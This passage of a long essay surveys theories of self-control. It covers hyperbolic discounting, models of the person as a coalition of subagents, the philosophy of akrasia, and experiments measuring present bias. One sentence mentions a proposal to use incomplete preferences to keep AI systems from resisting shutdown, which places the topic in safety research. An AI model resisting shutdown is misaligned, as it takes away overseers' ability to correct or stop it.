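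*Is resolve mainly about resisting hyperbolic discounting?* (2021) challenges the starting point of Ainslie's account, arguing that he gives delay too much weight. On this view, animals in the wild rarely face two rewards that differ only in timing, and people's real difficulty is uncertainty, which they learn to manage with their culture's methods for measuring risk. Ainslie replied that animals discount hyperbolically over delays of a few seconds in repeated trials, and that people do so even for hypothetical rewards they are told are certain. But after a lifetime of broken promises, people may not be able to treat a reward as certain just because an experimenter asks them to.

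Direct evidence of self-prediction is still scarce. Yves Le Yaouanq and Peter Schwardmann had about 200 adults do long, boring tasks a week apart, and asked them beforehand how much the first session would change their forecast for the second. The participants showed little sign of expecting to learn about themselves. Ainslie objected that nobody had asked them to exercise self-control, so they probably didn't regard their forecasts as resolutions.

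He suggested scanning the brains of people who already have a strict rule tied to the calendar, such as not smoking on the Sabbath, while they face the temptation on that day and on others. If resolve replaces suppression, the lateral prefrontal cortex should be less active on the day when the rule applies. A smoker who had stopped thinking about cigarettes on Saturdays would show the same pattern, however, so researchers would need to scan people while the rule was still new.

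## The person as a standing coalition of subagents

In Ainslie's account, a person's interests conflict because a single discount curve gives near rewards extra weight. Other theorists start from subagents, parts of the person that want different things. The subagents last for years, and only their influence on behavior rises and falls. On this view, a smoker has one part that wants tobacco and another that wants healthy lungs, and both are present every day. Models of successive selves instead give the person a new self each day.

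### Selves that take turns

The economist Thomas Schelling spent much of his career on bargaining and arms control, and later studied how people bargain with themselves. In *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980), he recalled seeing a film about an Antarctic expedition as a boy and deciding to toughen himself by sleeping with one blanket too few. He was warm when he made that decision at bedtime, but the cold boy who woke in the night cursed the warm one and resolved to put the blanket back the next day. At the next bedtime the warm boy was in charge again, and he always left the blanket off.

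Schelling doubted that different discount rates could explain conflicts within a person. Someone who furiously scratches a rash would need a discount rate of something like 100 per cent a minute. Someone who resolves to run three miles every morning may do so because they have forgotten how unpleasant running is, not because they are far-sighted.

He also separated these conflicts from ordinary changes of mood. In the lecture *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), he describes a traveller who knows they will want to watch a film that night and so makes sure the hotel room has a television. Another knows the same thing and so asks for a room without one. The first behaves as if a manager were treating all their moods fairly. Schelling thought the second had no such manager, only selves that alternate in command, each with strong views about what happens while another is in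 charge. His model therefore lacks the permanent planner of Shefrin and Thaler. It also gives the wayward self an advantage he had already pointed out in *Egonomics, or the art of self-management* (1978), which is that it needs control only occasionally to spoil the other's plan.

Schelling wrote only that people act *as if* they had two selves, and declined to say whether they really do. Jon Elster was more openly sceptical in his introduction to the essay collection *The Multiple Self* (1985). He thought that, outside pathological cases, there is one person who has conflicting motives and is responsible for reconciling them.

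### A mind made of smaller parts

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, took the idea of subagents literally. His book *The Society of Mind* (1986) explains thinking as the work of many simple processes, which he called agents, none of them intelligent on its own. In the section *Conflict*, a child at play has an agent for building towers and another for smashing them. Both work under an agent for playing with blocks, which competes with eating and sleeping. Minsky's principle of non-compromise, as Nygren's *Glossary of Terms* gives it, is that a long conflict among an agent's subordinates weakens the agent against its rivals. A child who can't settle whether to build or smash will therefore soon be doing something else.

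In *The Conservative Self*, Minsky gives an example of self-control without a central ruler. He was getting sleepy over a problem and imagined that a competitor, Professor Challenger, was about to solve it. The anger kept him working for a while, although that kind of problem did not interest Challenger. Minsky thought that the process responsible for work could not switch off sleep or directly switch on anger, so it had to arouse anger through a fantasy. In *Emotional Exploitation*, part of a later book, he argues that direct control would be too dangerous, because people who could simply turn off sleep would wear themselves out.

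Kaj Sotala, a Finnish writer, drew together several such theories in a series of essays that he began in 2019. He combined Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy that treats a patient's "parts" as having their own purposes, with the theory that specialised processes in the brain compete to broadcast information to all the others. In his account, many parts exist to protect the person from old pain. Some plan ahead to keep the pain from coming up, and others distract the person when it does. A heavy drinker might have one part that plans a careful week and another that turns to drink whenever shame breaks through, both to protect the drinker from that shame.

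### Consistent members, inconsistent group

A coalition's preferences can also change over time when those of its members do not. Suppose a person has two parts that enjoy the same things and discount exponentially, one with a yearly factor of 0.9 and the other with 0.5. The person weights each future reward by the average of the weights the two parts give it.

| Years until the reward | Patient part | Impatient part | Average | Share of the previous year's average |
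|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 70 per cent |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 76 per cent |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 81 per cent |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.001 | 0.17 | 90 per cent |

The joint weight falls by 30 per cent in the first year but by only 10 per cent in the tenth, because by then the impatient part gives future rewards so little weight that the joint discount rate is close to the patient part's.

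Suppose this person can choose between 10 units and 13 units a year later. The patient part always prefers to wait because it values 13 units a year away at 11.7, while the impatient part always prefers the 10 units because it values 13 units a year away at 6.5. Two years before the 10 units are available, the average of the two parts' valuations is 5.30 for the 10 units and 5.55 for the 13, so the person plans to wait. A year later the averages are 7.00 and 6.89, so the person now plans to take the 10 units.

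A large enough group reproduces Ainslie's curve exactly. Give each member a discount rate r, so that it weights a reward at delay D by e^(−rD), and let the share of members with rate r fall off in proportion to e^(−r/k). The average weight is then

(1/k) ∫ e^(−r/k) e^(−rD) dr = 1/(1+kD),

with the integral running over all rates from zero upwards.

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved a more general result. If the members share one stream of consumption and differ at all in how they discount it, every way of combining their preferences is time-inconsistent, unless it obeys one member or sometimes passes over a plan that all of them would prefer. Adding up the members' utilities, as in the example, always produces a present bias. Voting can also produce cycles, in which the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In *Collective Time Preferences*, they concluded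 that a decision maker with several "personalities" must be time-inconsistent, even if all the personalities get the same enjoyment from the same things. In their experiments, three quarters of the people acting as "social planners" showed a present bias, and fewer than 2 per cent were time-consistent. These results are evidence about how people choose for a group, but they don't show that a person is made up of subagents.

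Millner and Heal show in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* that the impossibility depends on time invariance, Halevy's condition that people judge a payment by its distance from the day of choosing. A group that gives up this condition can keep to its plans. In the example, the two parts would have to keep using the weights set at the start for each later year, instead of returning to equal shares every year. After two years the patient part's weight would be 0.81 and the impatient part's 0.25, which gives the patient part 76 per cent of the influence. After ten years it would have more than 99 per cent. The person stays consistent by handing control to the patient part, so the impatient part has good reason to demand an equal share again.

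### A committee in which everyone has a veto

The parts of a coalition could agree to make a change only when none of them objects, rather than average their preferences. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, proposed this rule in *Why Subagents?* (2019). He imagines someone who prefers any topping to a plain cheese pizza, and prefers pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone. Between pepperoni and mushroom, they keep whichever they already have. Economists call such preferences incomplete, because some pairs of options have no ranking.

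This person doesn't rank pepperoni against mushroom and won't swap either for the other, whereas an indifferent person would swap back and forth as long as it cost nothing. No utility function over toppings describes these preferences, but nobody can exploit them. To take money from someone by trading, a dealer needs preferences that run in a circle, so that the person pays for each swap and ends up where they began. This person only swaps cheese for one topping, and one topping for both.

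A committee of two behaves this way if one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and each can veto any trade. Wentworth shows that whenever there are finitely many options and the preferences contain no cycles, some committee of utility maximisers, each with a veto, makes the same choices.

The committee's preferences can also depend on its past. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone prefers New York to Boston if they have just come from Washington, and Boston to New York if they have come from Philadelphia. He treats "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as different states, with no way to trade one for the other. Financial markets are similar, because traders' wealth depends on past trades, so the same prices can lead to different holdings. Wentworth thinks human choice also depends on history, and suggests that people mostly behave like committees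 of this kind.

The veto model explains stubbornness better than it explains weakness of will. Schelling describes a smoker who grinds his cigarettes down the waste disposal and three hours later is looking for an open shop. In a committee with vetoes, the part that likes tobacco would block the destruction of the cigarettes, and if there were none, the part that wants healthy lungs would block the purchase. The smoker's preferences run in a circle, and he pays for the cigarettes twice. Readers of the essay raised a related doubt, and one suggested that unanimity means agreement among the parts strong enough to block a particular decision. That makes the model more realistic, but the theorist then has to say which parts are strong, and when.

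### Deals between the members

Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) credit the argument to Nate Soares. They took it up after the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed incomplete preferences as a way to stop AI systems from resisting shutdown. In one example, two people who each have a veto must share a pizza, and they value the toppings like this.

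| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a move from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy.

Suppose, with invented odds, that David and John start with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. If they have mushroom, somebody offers them anchovy, and if they have anchovy, somebody offers them pepperoni. If each vetoes the trade he dislikes, they keep what they started with, and the average outcome is worth 2 to David and 1.5 to John. If each accepts that trade instead, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, and the average rises to 2.5 for David and 2 for John.

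The deal has to benefit both men. If they start with anchovy three times in four, David loses more than he gains when both give up their vetoes, and his average drops from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing. If John always gives up his veto and David gives his up one time in three, anchovy stays as likely as before, a quarter of the outcomes move from mushroom to pepperoni, and both men gain 0.25 on average. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a committee will keep making such deals until its remaining preferences fit a single utility function.

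They acknowledge several weak points. The members must expect the same offers, and the basic version has them ignore the future while trading but plan for it when they sign the contract. The contract is also hard to enforce within one person. David will want his veto back once he is holding an anchovy pizza, and no court can make one part of a mind keep its promise to another. In Ainslie's account, only the fear of losing future cooperation restrains a person's interests.

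Defenders of incomplete preferences accept the arithmetic but reject the conclusion, because the loss comes from looking only one step ahead and moving only to something preferred. An agent could instead compare whole plans in advance and never pick one when it prefers another. In the half-and-half case, it would plan to accept both trades. Taking the pepperoni when it arrived would not go against any preference, since the agent has none between pepperoni and anchovy. It would avoid the loss without ranking all the toppings. The plan does settle some choices that the preferences left open, but only those that the agent's plans depend on.

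Completing one's preferences may also be a loss in itself. Before having children, a person may have no preference among the many children they could have. Afterwards, they would refuse to exchange their child for an equally delightful one plus a small sum of money. Refusing means giving up the money, but few parents would take a pill that made them willing to trade.

### Agreeing on how to decide

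In 2025 Richard Ngo, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, proposed a theory of what the parts of a person could agree on if they can bargain, which he calls coalitional agency. According to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, a group of expected-utility maximisers that forms a single maximiser should use a weighted average of its members' utilities. Ngo thinks this is too inflexible. Suppose Alice and Bob each care only about how much cake they get, and value every cake equally. If Alice's weight is higher, the joint agent gives her all the cake, and if Bob's is higher, he gets it all. With equal weights the joint agent is indifferent to who gets it, so a tiny incentive could send everything to either of them. They could toss a coin, but a maximiser never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results, and the loser will want to back out. Alice and Bob also each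 have a reason to lie about how much they like cake.

Ngo expects the members to agree on a procedure instead, and to look for one in which honesty is each member's best strategy, as when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a slice. Members could also each take charge of one kind of decision, or vote. Within a single person, such an agreement might look like a rule that Friday evenings belong to the family whatever is happening at work. Such a rule also covers cases nobody foresaw when making it. In Ngo's fuller sketch, parts bet against each other to settle what to expect, bid for control to settle what to do, and vote to settle what to value. Each part may itself be a coalition of smaller ones.

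Critics replied that Alice and Bob had given up on the joint agent too quickly. Suppose they have 10 coins a day, and each day a cake costs one coin for one of them and two for the other, at random. If they split the coins evenly, each gets 3.75 cakes a day on average. If they spend all the coins on whoever's cakes are cheaper that day, each averages 5. Ngo accepted the point for ideal bargainers. But the arrangement rewards Alice for lying about her costs, and Bob will drop out if he learns that his cakes will always cost more. Ngo describes his own theory as vague and tentative, and it has not yet produced a prediction about people that a simpler model would miss.

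### Looking for the parts

A theorist can describe almost any behaviour as the work of some committee, so calling a person a committee explains little by itself. Wentworth's model rules out circular preferences, but it also lets a modeller split one visible state into several, as with New York. If "has cigarettes after a calm day" and "has cigarettes after a bad day" count as different states, Schelling's smoker never returns to his starting state, and his preferences are no longer circular. The model therefore excludes the smoker's behaviour only if the theorist fixes the list of states beforehand. The averaged discounters are even harder to test. Their joint weight follows the same formula as a hyperbolic chooser's, so no set of choices between dated rewards can distinguish the group from a single person.

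Wentworth would bet that a complete scan of a human brain would reveal several optimisers negotiating. Livnat and Pippenger (2006), in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, show mathematically that such a design need not be a defect. Neither the bet nor the proof establishes what human brains are like. Existing scans support a single value signal for immediate and delayed rewards, though parts with different goals could still share a common scale, as Ainslie's interests do. Patients in therapy often describe their parts in detail, but their therapists have usually taught them to talk that way.

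Better evidence would identify a subagent by something other than the choice it is supposed to explain. Sotala's account predicts that the drinker will relapse after humiliations, even when alcohol has been within reach all week, while a theory based only on delay predicts that the risk comes when a drink is close. A defender of the single-agent view can answer that shame makes a drink more valuable, so the test would also need to measure how much the person enjoys drinking when ashamed.

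Discounting may also depend on the kind of reward. In 1997 Gregory Madden and colleagues found that opioid-dependent patients discounted heroin much more steeply than money. Someone with one discount curve for everything should discount both alike, so the finding gives some support to the idea of separate motives with separate time horizons. But a single agent could also discount each good at a different rate, and the patients' choices between rewards available at different times can't rule that out.

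## Acting against one's own best judgment

Someone can light a cigarette while thinking it would be better not to. Philosophers call this akrasia, a Greek word for lack of control, and define it as acting freely and intentionally against one's own judgment of what is best. The person still holds that judgment while acting, so a hyperbolic chooser is never akratic. When such a chooser takes the 5 units instead of the 12, they value the 5 more at that moment, even if they thought otherwise a week ago.

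Acting against one's best judgment means freely doing one thing while believing that another is better all things considered. *Weakness of Will* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the example of Jimmy, who picks a chocolate mousse over a bowl of dry cereal that he judges healthier. Nobody finds this odd, because he thinks the mousse is the better dessert all things considered. Joseph, by contrast, does one thing while convinced that another is better all things considered. Many people's first reaction is to doubt this description, because we expect people who choose freely to choose what they think best.

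### Socrates, Plato and Aristotle

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denies that akrasia, or acting against one's own best judgment, ever happens. Most people, he complains, think anger, fear or pleasure can drag knowledge about like a slave, and they explain bad behaviour by saying that pleasure overcame the person. He argues that these people really count only pleasure as good and only pain as bad. They condemn overindulgence because it leads to disease and poverty, and they approve of surgery because it leads to health. "Pleasure" and "good" then mean the same thing, and replacing one word with the other turns their explanation into the claim that someone knowingly does evil because good overcame them. Socrates finds this ridiculous. It can only mean that the person accepted a greater evil in return for a lesser good, and he thinks nobody does that knowingly.

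Plato's Socrates argues that people who are said to be overcome by pleasure have misjudged the amounts of pleasure and pain involved. Objects look bigger when they are close, and he suggests that pleasures do too. An art of measurement would correct the illusion, so he considers being overcome by pleasure a kind of ignorance.

This is a good description of a preference reversal. The person who takes the 5 units has come to see them as the larger reward. But people might still sometimes take the 5 units while knowing that the 12 are worth more. To rule that out, Socrates has to assume that people always pursue what they believe to be the greater good, which his opponents deny.

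In the *Republic*, Plato gives a different account, in which the soul has parts. Socrates argues that one thing cannot do opposite things at the same time, in the same respect and towards the same object. A man can stand still while waving his arms only because one part of him rests while another moves. Some thirsty people refuse to drink because something in them forbids it while something else urges them to drink, so reason and appetite must be different parts. Socrates uses the story of Leontius to identify a third part, spirit. Leontius wanted to look at some corpses and was disgusted with himself for wanting to. He covered his face for a while, then ran up to the bodies and angrily told his eyes to enjoy the sight. His anger sided with reason against his appetite, even though he gave in.

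If the soul is divided, akrasia (acting against one's own best judgment) is easy to explain, since appetite can win while reason's judgment stays the same. Plato argues for the division from the principle that one thing cannot do opposite things in the same respect at the same time. But the thirsty person wants the drink because it would quench their thirst and refuses it because it would make them ill. Those are different respects, so an undivided person could both want and refuse the drink, which weakens the argument.

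In Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle explains akrasia as a failure to use what one knows, without relying on a fight between parts of the soul. People who are asleep, mad or drunk can have knowledge without using it, and he thinks strong desire puts the body in a similar state. Acting on knowledge also takes both a general rule and a fact about the case at hand. Someone may know that dry food is good for people and that a certain kind of food is dry, but fail to apply the fact that the food in front of them is of that kind. They can still recite the rule, much as a drunk can recite the verses of Empedocles. They regain their knowledge when the condition passes, as a drunk does.

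Aristotle concludes that Socrates was nearly right. Desire interferes with a person's grasp of the particular case, but it does not overpower their general knowledge. Animals can't be akratic, because they have no general beliefs to act against. Aristotle also ranks the akratic person above the intemperate one, who pursues every pleasure and believes this is right, because the akratic person still holds the right principle.

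The comparison with drunkenness doesn't fit every case. The philosopher J. L. Austin described calmly taking two segments of an ice-cream dessert when there was one for each diner, and wrote that "we often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse."

### Davidson's three claims

In 1952 R. M. Hare revived Socrates' view that no one willingly acts against their own best judgment. He argued that when I judge that I ought to do something, I am answering the question "What shall I do?", which only a command to myself can answer. Sincerely accepting a command means carrying it out if I can. So if I don't do what I say I ought to do, either I was unable to, like Medea in the grip of her passions, or I meant only that other people would say I ought to. Neither description seems to fit J. L. Austin's diner, who calmly takes two portions of ice cream when there is one for each person.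 Hare replied that denying any special tie between action and judgments about what is best has a worse result, because choosing the worse option should then be no stranger than judging one stone the roundest and picking up another.

Donald Davidson tried in 1970 to keep the tie and still allow akrasia. He found three claims plausible that seem unable to be true together:

- If someone wants to do *a* more than *b* and believes they are free to do either, then they will do *a* if they do either one intentionally.
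- If someone judges that it would be better to do *a* than *b*, they want to do *a* more than *b*.
- People sometimes do *b* intentionally, believing that they could do *a*, while judging that *a* would be better, all things considered.

A dieter judges it better to refuse a slice of cake than to eat it. If people want more what they judge better, she wants to refuse the cake more than she wants to eat it. If people who act intentionally do what they want more, she can't eat the cake intentionally. Yet Davidson was certain that people do intentionally act against their better judgment. *On Two Solutions to Akrasia* notes that his definition of such action covers judgments about law or etiquette as well as morality.

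Davidson's solution relies on the words "all things considered", which appear in his description of akrasia but not in the claim that links judging to wanting. Suppose someone is choosing between a week in Paris and a week in Peoria, Illinois. Peoria is better in light of the cost, and Paris is better in light of the food. A person can consistently accept both statements, so neither is enough to establish that one holiday is simply better. A judgment all things considered has the same form but a longer list of considerations, as in "in light of the cost, the food and everything else I think relevant, Paris is better". Concluding that Paris is better, without that qualification, is a further step. Similarly, a detective may think that all his evidence points to one suspect without yet having concluded that the suspect did it.

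Davidson's dieter judges that refusing the cake is better in light of everything she has considered, but she never concludes unconditionally that refusing is better. *Davidson on Actions* (Li, 2014) explains that she instead draws an unconditional conclusion from the competing considerations, here the appeal of the cake, and acts on that. All three claims can then be true. She hasn't contradicted herself, but she is irrational because she violates what Davidson calls the principle of continence, which tells people to do what they judge best on the basis of all the available relevant reasons. She has a reason to eat the cake but, in her own judgment, no adequate reason to eat it rather than refuse.

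Michael Bratman replied in 1979 with the case of Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine although he needs a clear head in the morning. When a friend asks how he can have thought it best to drink, Sam says he isn't stupid enough to think that. He thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. Sam seems to have already reached a conclusion, unlike Poirot waiting for more evidence. Davidson has to say that Sam is wrong about his own mind, which is close to what Hare would have said. Tenenbaum, in *A Companion to the Philosophy of Action*, notes that many philosophers deny that the weak-willed person reaches an unconditional judgment in favour of what they do.

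Another option is to give up the claim that people most want what they judge best. Alfred Mele argues that how strongly a person desires something can be out of line with how good they judge it to be, and that rewards that seem near can influence people out of proportion to the value they place on them after reflection. On this view the hyperbolic curve might describe how strongly someone wants a reward, not how good they think it is, and some people who take the 5 units would be akratic after all. Critics ask how such a person differs from someone acting under compulsion, since the desire that moves them is alien to their own judgment. One answer is to ask whether a modest incentive would have stopped them. Austin's diner would presumably have taken one portion if a colleague had been watching closely.

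### A partitioned mind

Even if Davidson was right in 1970, he had shown only that akrasia involves no contradiction, and had not explained how someone who accepts the principle of continence comes to act against it. In "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982) he described a man who trips on a branch in a park and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the way home it occurs to the man that the branch may be sticking out of the hedge, so he gets off his tram, goes back and returns the branch to the path. Suppose he had judged that, all things considered, going back was not worth the trouble. He had already taken his wish to move the branch into account in reaching that judgment, but the wish then caused him to ignore his principle of acting on such judgments. It gave him a motive for ignoring the principle but no reason to think the principle wrong.

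One person's mental state can cause another's without being a reason for it. In Davidson's example, someone grows a beautiful flower to lure a neighbour into the garden. The gardener's wish causes the neighbour's craving to see the flower, but it isn't the neighbour's reason for coming in. Davidson suggested that the same thing can happen within one mind if the mind has parts. Marcia Cavell's introduction to *Problems of Rationality* (2004), which reprints Davidson's essay, describes these parts as semi-independent structures of interlocking beliefs, desires, emotions and memories. Davidson thought Freud's explanations of irrationality could be understood in this way.

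Davidson's parts of the mind are much less like agents than the subagents of a coalition are. He later said that he meant a single mind that is not fully integrated, not two minds that each act like an agent. He also drew the boundary between parts wherever one mental state causes another without being a reason for it. The partition therefore describes the irrationality more than it independently explains it, much as theorists can invent a committee to suit any choice.

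John Heil argued that no partition of the mind is needed. Someone may insult a person against their better judgment simply because their desire to do it is stronger than its rank among their reasons would suggest. *Davidson on Irrationality and Division* defends Davidson against this argument. The strength of the desire explains the insult, but a defender can say that it doesn't explain why the person's principle of acting on their best judgment had no effect. Masako Ota (2005), writing in Japanese on how to explain irrational beliefs, called the partition hopeless because it seems inconsistent with Davidson's own view that a belief has its content only as part of a whole network. Davidson could answer that the parts overlap, though the partition explains less as the overlap grows. *Acting against your better judgement* (2021), a chapter in a book on Davidson, offers a milder division, in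 which a weak-willed person makes one judgment from their actual perspective and another from the perspective they think they ought to have.

### Two dieters

Two dieters, Anna and Ben, decide on Monday to refuse the cake at Friday's office party, and on Friday both eat it. With the cake in front of her, Anna now thinks a slice is worth the setback. Ben still thinks he should refuse, but eats it anyway. Anna's preference has reversed, while Ben has acted against his own judgment, which philosophers call akrasia. An economist who recorded only their plans and choices could not tell the two cases apart.

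Someone would have to ask Ben and Anna at the table what they judge best, and their answers might mislead. Ben could be paying lip service to his doctor's opinion, as Hare would suspect, and Anna could be making excuses. Economic models often don't settle the question either. When Gul and Pesendorfer's diner gives in to the burger, u still ranks the salad higher, while u + v ranks the burger higher. The diner has acted against their own judgment, like Ben, if u represents that judgment, but not if u + v does.

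On the traditional view, Ben looks more irrational than Anna because he acts against a judgment he still holds. Alison McIntyre objected in 2006 that this gives people a perverse incentive to rationalise, since Ben could escape the charge by persuading himself, as he was about to eat the cake, that it was a good idea. She argues that staying clear-headed about one's reasons while failing to act on them is usually better than rationalising, and can even be a modest accomplishment.

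### Plans and resolutions

Richard Holton argued in 1999 that weakness of will is giving up an intention too easily, not akrasia, and that this is what ordinary people mean by the term. Someone who gives up a planned five-mile run because they broke a leg that morning isn't weak-willed. But people form some intentions, which Holton calls resolutions, to hold out against feelings they expect to have later. A runner who resolves on Monday to run on Tuesday because they expect to feel lazy, and then stays in because they feel lazy, is weak-willed, whether or not they think on Tuesday that staying in is best.

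The table shows how this applies to Anna, Ben and two of their colleagues. Carla never made a resolution. Dev made one, but then found out that a friend had baked the cake for him as a farewell present.

| Friday's cake-eater | Has their judgment reversed since Monday? | Akrasia | Weakness of will, for Holton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben still thinks refusing is best | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anna now thinks eating is best, because the cake is there | Yes | No | Yes |
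| Carla thinks refusing is best but had made no resolution | No | Yes | No |
| Dev now thinks eating is best, because of what he has learned | Yes, for a new reason | No | No |

Mele tested Holton's claim about ordinary usage with surveys and concluded that people count someone as weak-willed for acting either against their judgment or against a resolution. May and Holton (2012), in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, ran further experiments and proposed that the everyday concept is a loose cluster to which several factors contribute. Stroud and Svirsky (2025) note in *Notes to Weakness of Will* that Holton had become less sure of his original reading. Abandoning a resolution and acting against one's judgment remain distinct, whatever people call them. Nick Heather argues that addiction typically involves both, and Edmund Henden replies that many addicts make an effort to abstain that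 would normally be enough, so it is wrong to call them weak.

Holton's account draws on Bratman's theory of planning, set out in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). People have too little time to reconsider everything, so they settle some questions early and let other decisions depend on them. Someone who has decided to fly to Boston on Friday buys a ticket and turns down a Friday lunch at home. An intention goes beyond a strong desire because it is meant to stay in place unless something relevant changes, and it commits the person to finding a way to carry it out and avoiding conflicting plans.

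Bratman discussed a pianist who plays at a club every night and dines beforehand with a friend who likes good wine. All day he would rather skip the wine and play well, but at dinner his preference reverses for an hour or so. Bratman argued that he can reasonably keep to his plan, partly because at the end of the evening he would regret drinking and be glad he had abstained. On this view the pianist is a single agent whose plans connect one hour to the next, not a series of selves making deals. Bratman's objection to Ainslie, that abstaining today doesn't cause abstaining tomorrow, belongs to the same line of thought. It is difficult to explain, however, why the regret should count at dinner, when the pianist prefers the wine. If he is a hyperbolic discounter who cares about regret, that preference already takes the regret into account, at a discount.

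### When the judgment is the mistake

Davidson thought akrasia was always irrational. Several philosophers have disagreed, because a person's judgment of what is best can be badly mistaken. In 1974 Jonathan Bennett drew attention to Huckleberry Finn, who travels with Jim, a man escaping slavery, in Mark Twain's novel. Huck believes he ought to turn Jim in, because Jim is Miss Watson's property, but he can't bring himself to do it when the chance comes. McIntyre pointed out in 1990 that Huck's judgment leaves out his friendship with Jim and much else that matters.

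Nomy Arpaly argued in 2000 that acting against one's best judgment can be more rational than following it. On her view, a person's best judgment "is just another belief". In her example, a student named Emily has always thought it best to get a doctorate in chemistry. Whenever she reconsiders, she dismisses her growing restlessness and sadness and decides to carry on. Her talents don't suit the subject, and the students who thrive in the programme are very unlike her. One day she quits on impulse, still believing that she should stay. Arpaly says that Emily is responding to good reasons without recognising them as reasons, and that her decision to quit fits most of her other beliefs and desires.

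Defenders of the traditional view reply that Emily still reasoned badly, however well things turned out, because she reached a conclusion and ignored it. Arpaly can accept that something went wrong, but she denies that consistency with one belief should outweigh consistency with everything else the person thinks and wants. Ben's judgment about his diet therefore settles the matter only if it is a good one. If he were already dangerously thin, eating the cake would be sensible.

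### Does acting require one self?

Of the views considered so far, Plato's *Republic* divides the person most sharply, into parts that can oppose each other. Davidson needs only compartments that let a desire have an effect without being a reason for it. Aristotle, Mele, Heil, Holton and Arpaly can all describe inner conflict as a mismatch among a single person's knowledge, desires and intentions. Akrasia alone is therefore weak evidence for a divided self.

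Christine Korsgaard argues that acting requires a unified self. In a 1989 reply to Derek Parfit, who had argued that personal identity is not what matters in survival, she started from the fact that a person has only one body. It can't both stay and leave, so a conflict between motives has to end in a single course of action. People making a decision also see themselves as something over and above their desires that chooses among them. The same reasoning extends over time. A career or a friendship takes years, so someone who pursues one now already treats the person who will carry it on as themselves.

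In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard argued that if a person's strongest desire simply moves her, something has happened in her but she has not acted. An action has to come from the whole person. Korsgaard reads the *Republic* as comparing the soul to a city with a constitution. A city acts when its recognised procedure produces the decision, even if some citizens voted against it. She also argues that nobody can will something for this occasion only, with no commitment about similar occasions, because nothing would then distinguish the person from the impulse of the moment. Ainslie's alcoholic who drinks "just this once" damages her forecast of her own behaviour. On Korsgaard's view, someone who made every choice that way would have no self to make forecasts about.

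One objection is that selves that take turns, or subagents that vote, could control a single body without anyone standing above them. Korsgaard's constitution also sounds a good deal like the procedure that Ngo's coalition agrees on. Her argument gives a reason to say that the whole person acts, but it doesn't show that the person has no parts.

Akrasia is also a difficulty for the view that only a unified person can act, because it becomes hard to say what Ben did when he ate the cake on purpose. Korsgaard answers that unity comes in degrees and that a bad action is a defective one. Tamar Schapiro, in work from 2021 and 2022, accepts a more radical answer. She thinks an inclination comes from an instinctive part of us, an "inner animal", and that a weak-willed person has stopped deciding and let the animal take over, rather than reasoned badly. Such a person has arguably not acted at all,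 though Schapiro insists that they remain responsible, since nobody can really be only their inner animal.

Huck Finn is a difficult case for both of them. By his own standards he fails to govern himself when he protects Jim, yet it is the best thing he does. Korsgaard could say that Huck's considered judgment never represented the whole of him. But then the unified self can't be identified with the part of a person that reasons explicitly, and an outside observer would have to decide which of Huck's motives represent him.

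## How large present bias is, in the laboratory and in daily life

Economists can't easily tell Ben's case from Anna's, but they can estimate β, the factor by which present-biased people discount everything that isn't immediate. The examples so far have mostly used a β of 0.5, but most measured values are much closer to 1.

### Price lists, sliders and boring work

The most common way to measure present bias is a price list. Each row offers a choice between a fixed later payment, say 50 dollars in a month, and a smaller payment today, which shrinks from row to row. The row where a person switches to the later payment shows what that payment is worth to them now. Suppose they switch at 44 dollars, but at 48 when both payments are moved a month later. The second answer gives a monthly δ of 48/50, or 0.96. The first gives βδ = 44/50 = 0.88, so β is about 0.92.

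That calculation assumes that 50 dollars is worth twice as much to someone as 25. In 2012 James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger introduced the Convex Time Budget to avoid this assumption. People divide a sum between two dates, and whatever they leave for the later date earns interest at a rate that varies from question to question. Their response to the interest rate shows how quickly the value of each extra dollar on one date falls for them. If they put more money on the sooner date when it is today than when it is in the future, the size of the difference gives β.

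Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, used the same method with work instead of money. Students at Berkeley transcribed blurry strings of Greek letters and completed rows of Tetris, at a little under a minute per task. In week 1 they divided the tasks between weeks 2 and 3, at several rates of exchange. In week 2, with the first batch due that day, they divided the tasks again. A random draw picked the one decision each student had to carry out. Everyone who finished received 100 dollars in week 7, so the students were choosing only when to work.

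In week 1 the students assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to week 2. When week 2 came they assigned 24.1, about 9 per cent fewer. To turn this into β, the researchers had to estimate how much harder the work gets as it piles up, and found that the burden of doing e tasks in a day grows roughly as e^1.59. A student who can swap tasks one for one between the weeks, and who doesn't discount the later week except through β, will then choose e₁ tasks now and e₂ next week so that

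(e₁/e₂)^0.59 = β.

When both weeks are in the future, the student splits 50 tasks into 25 and 25. On the day, with the estimated β of 0.888, the ratio of tasks done now to tasks left for later is 0.82, so the student does about 22.5 now and 27.5 later. This leaves out some compulsory tasks that everyone did each week. Because of present bias, the student in this experiment therefore puts off about two minutes of work.

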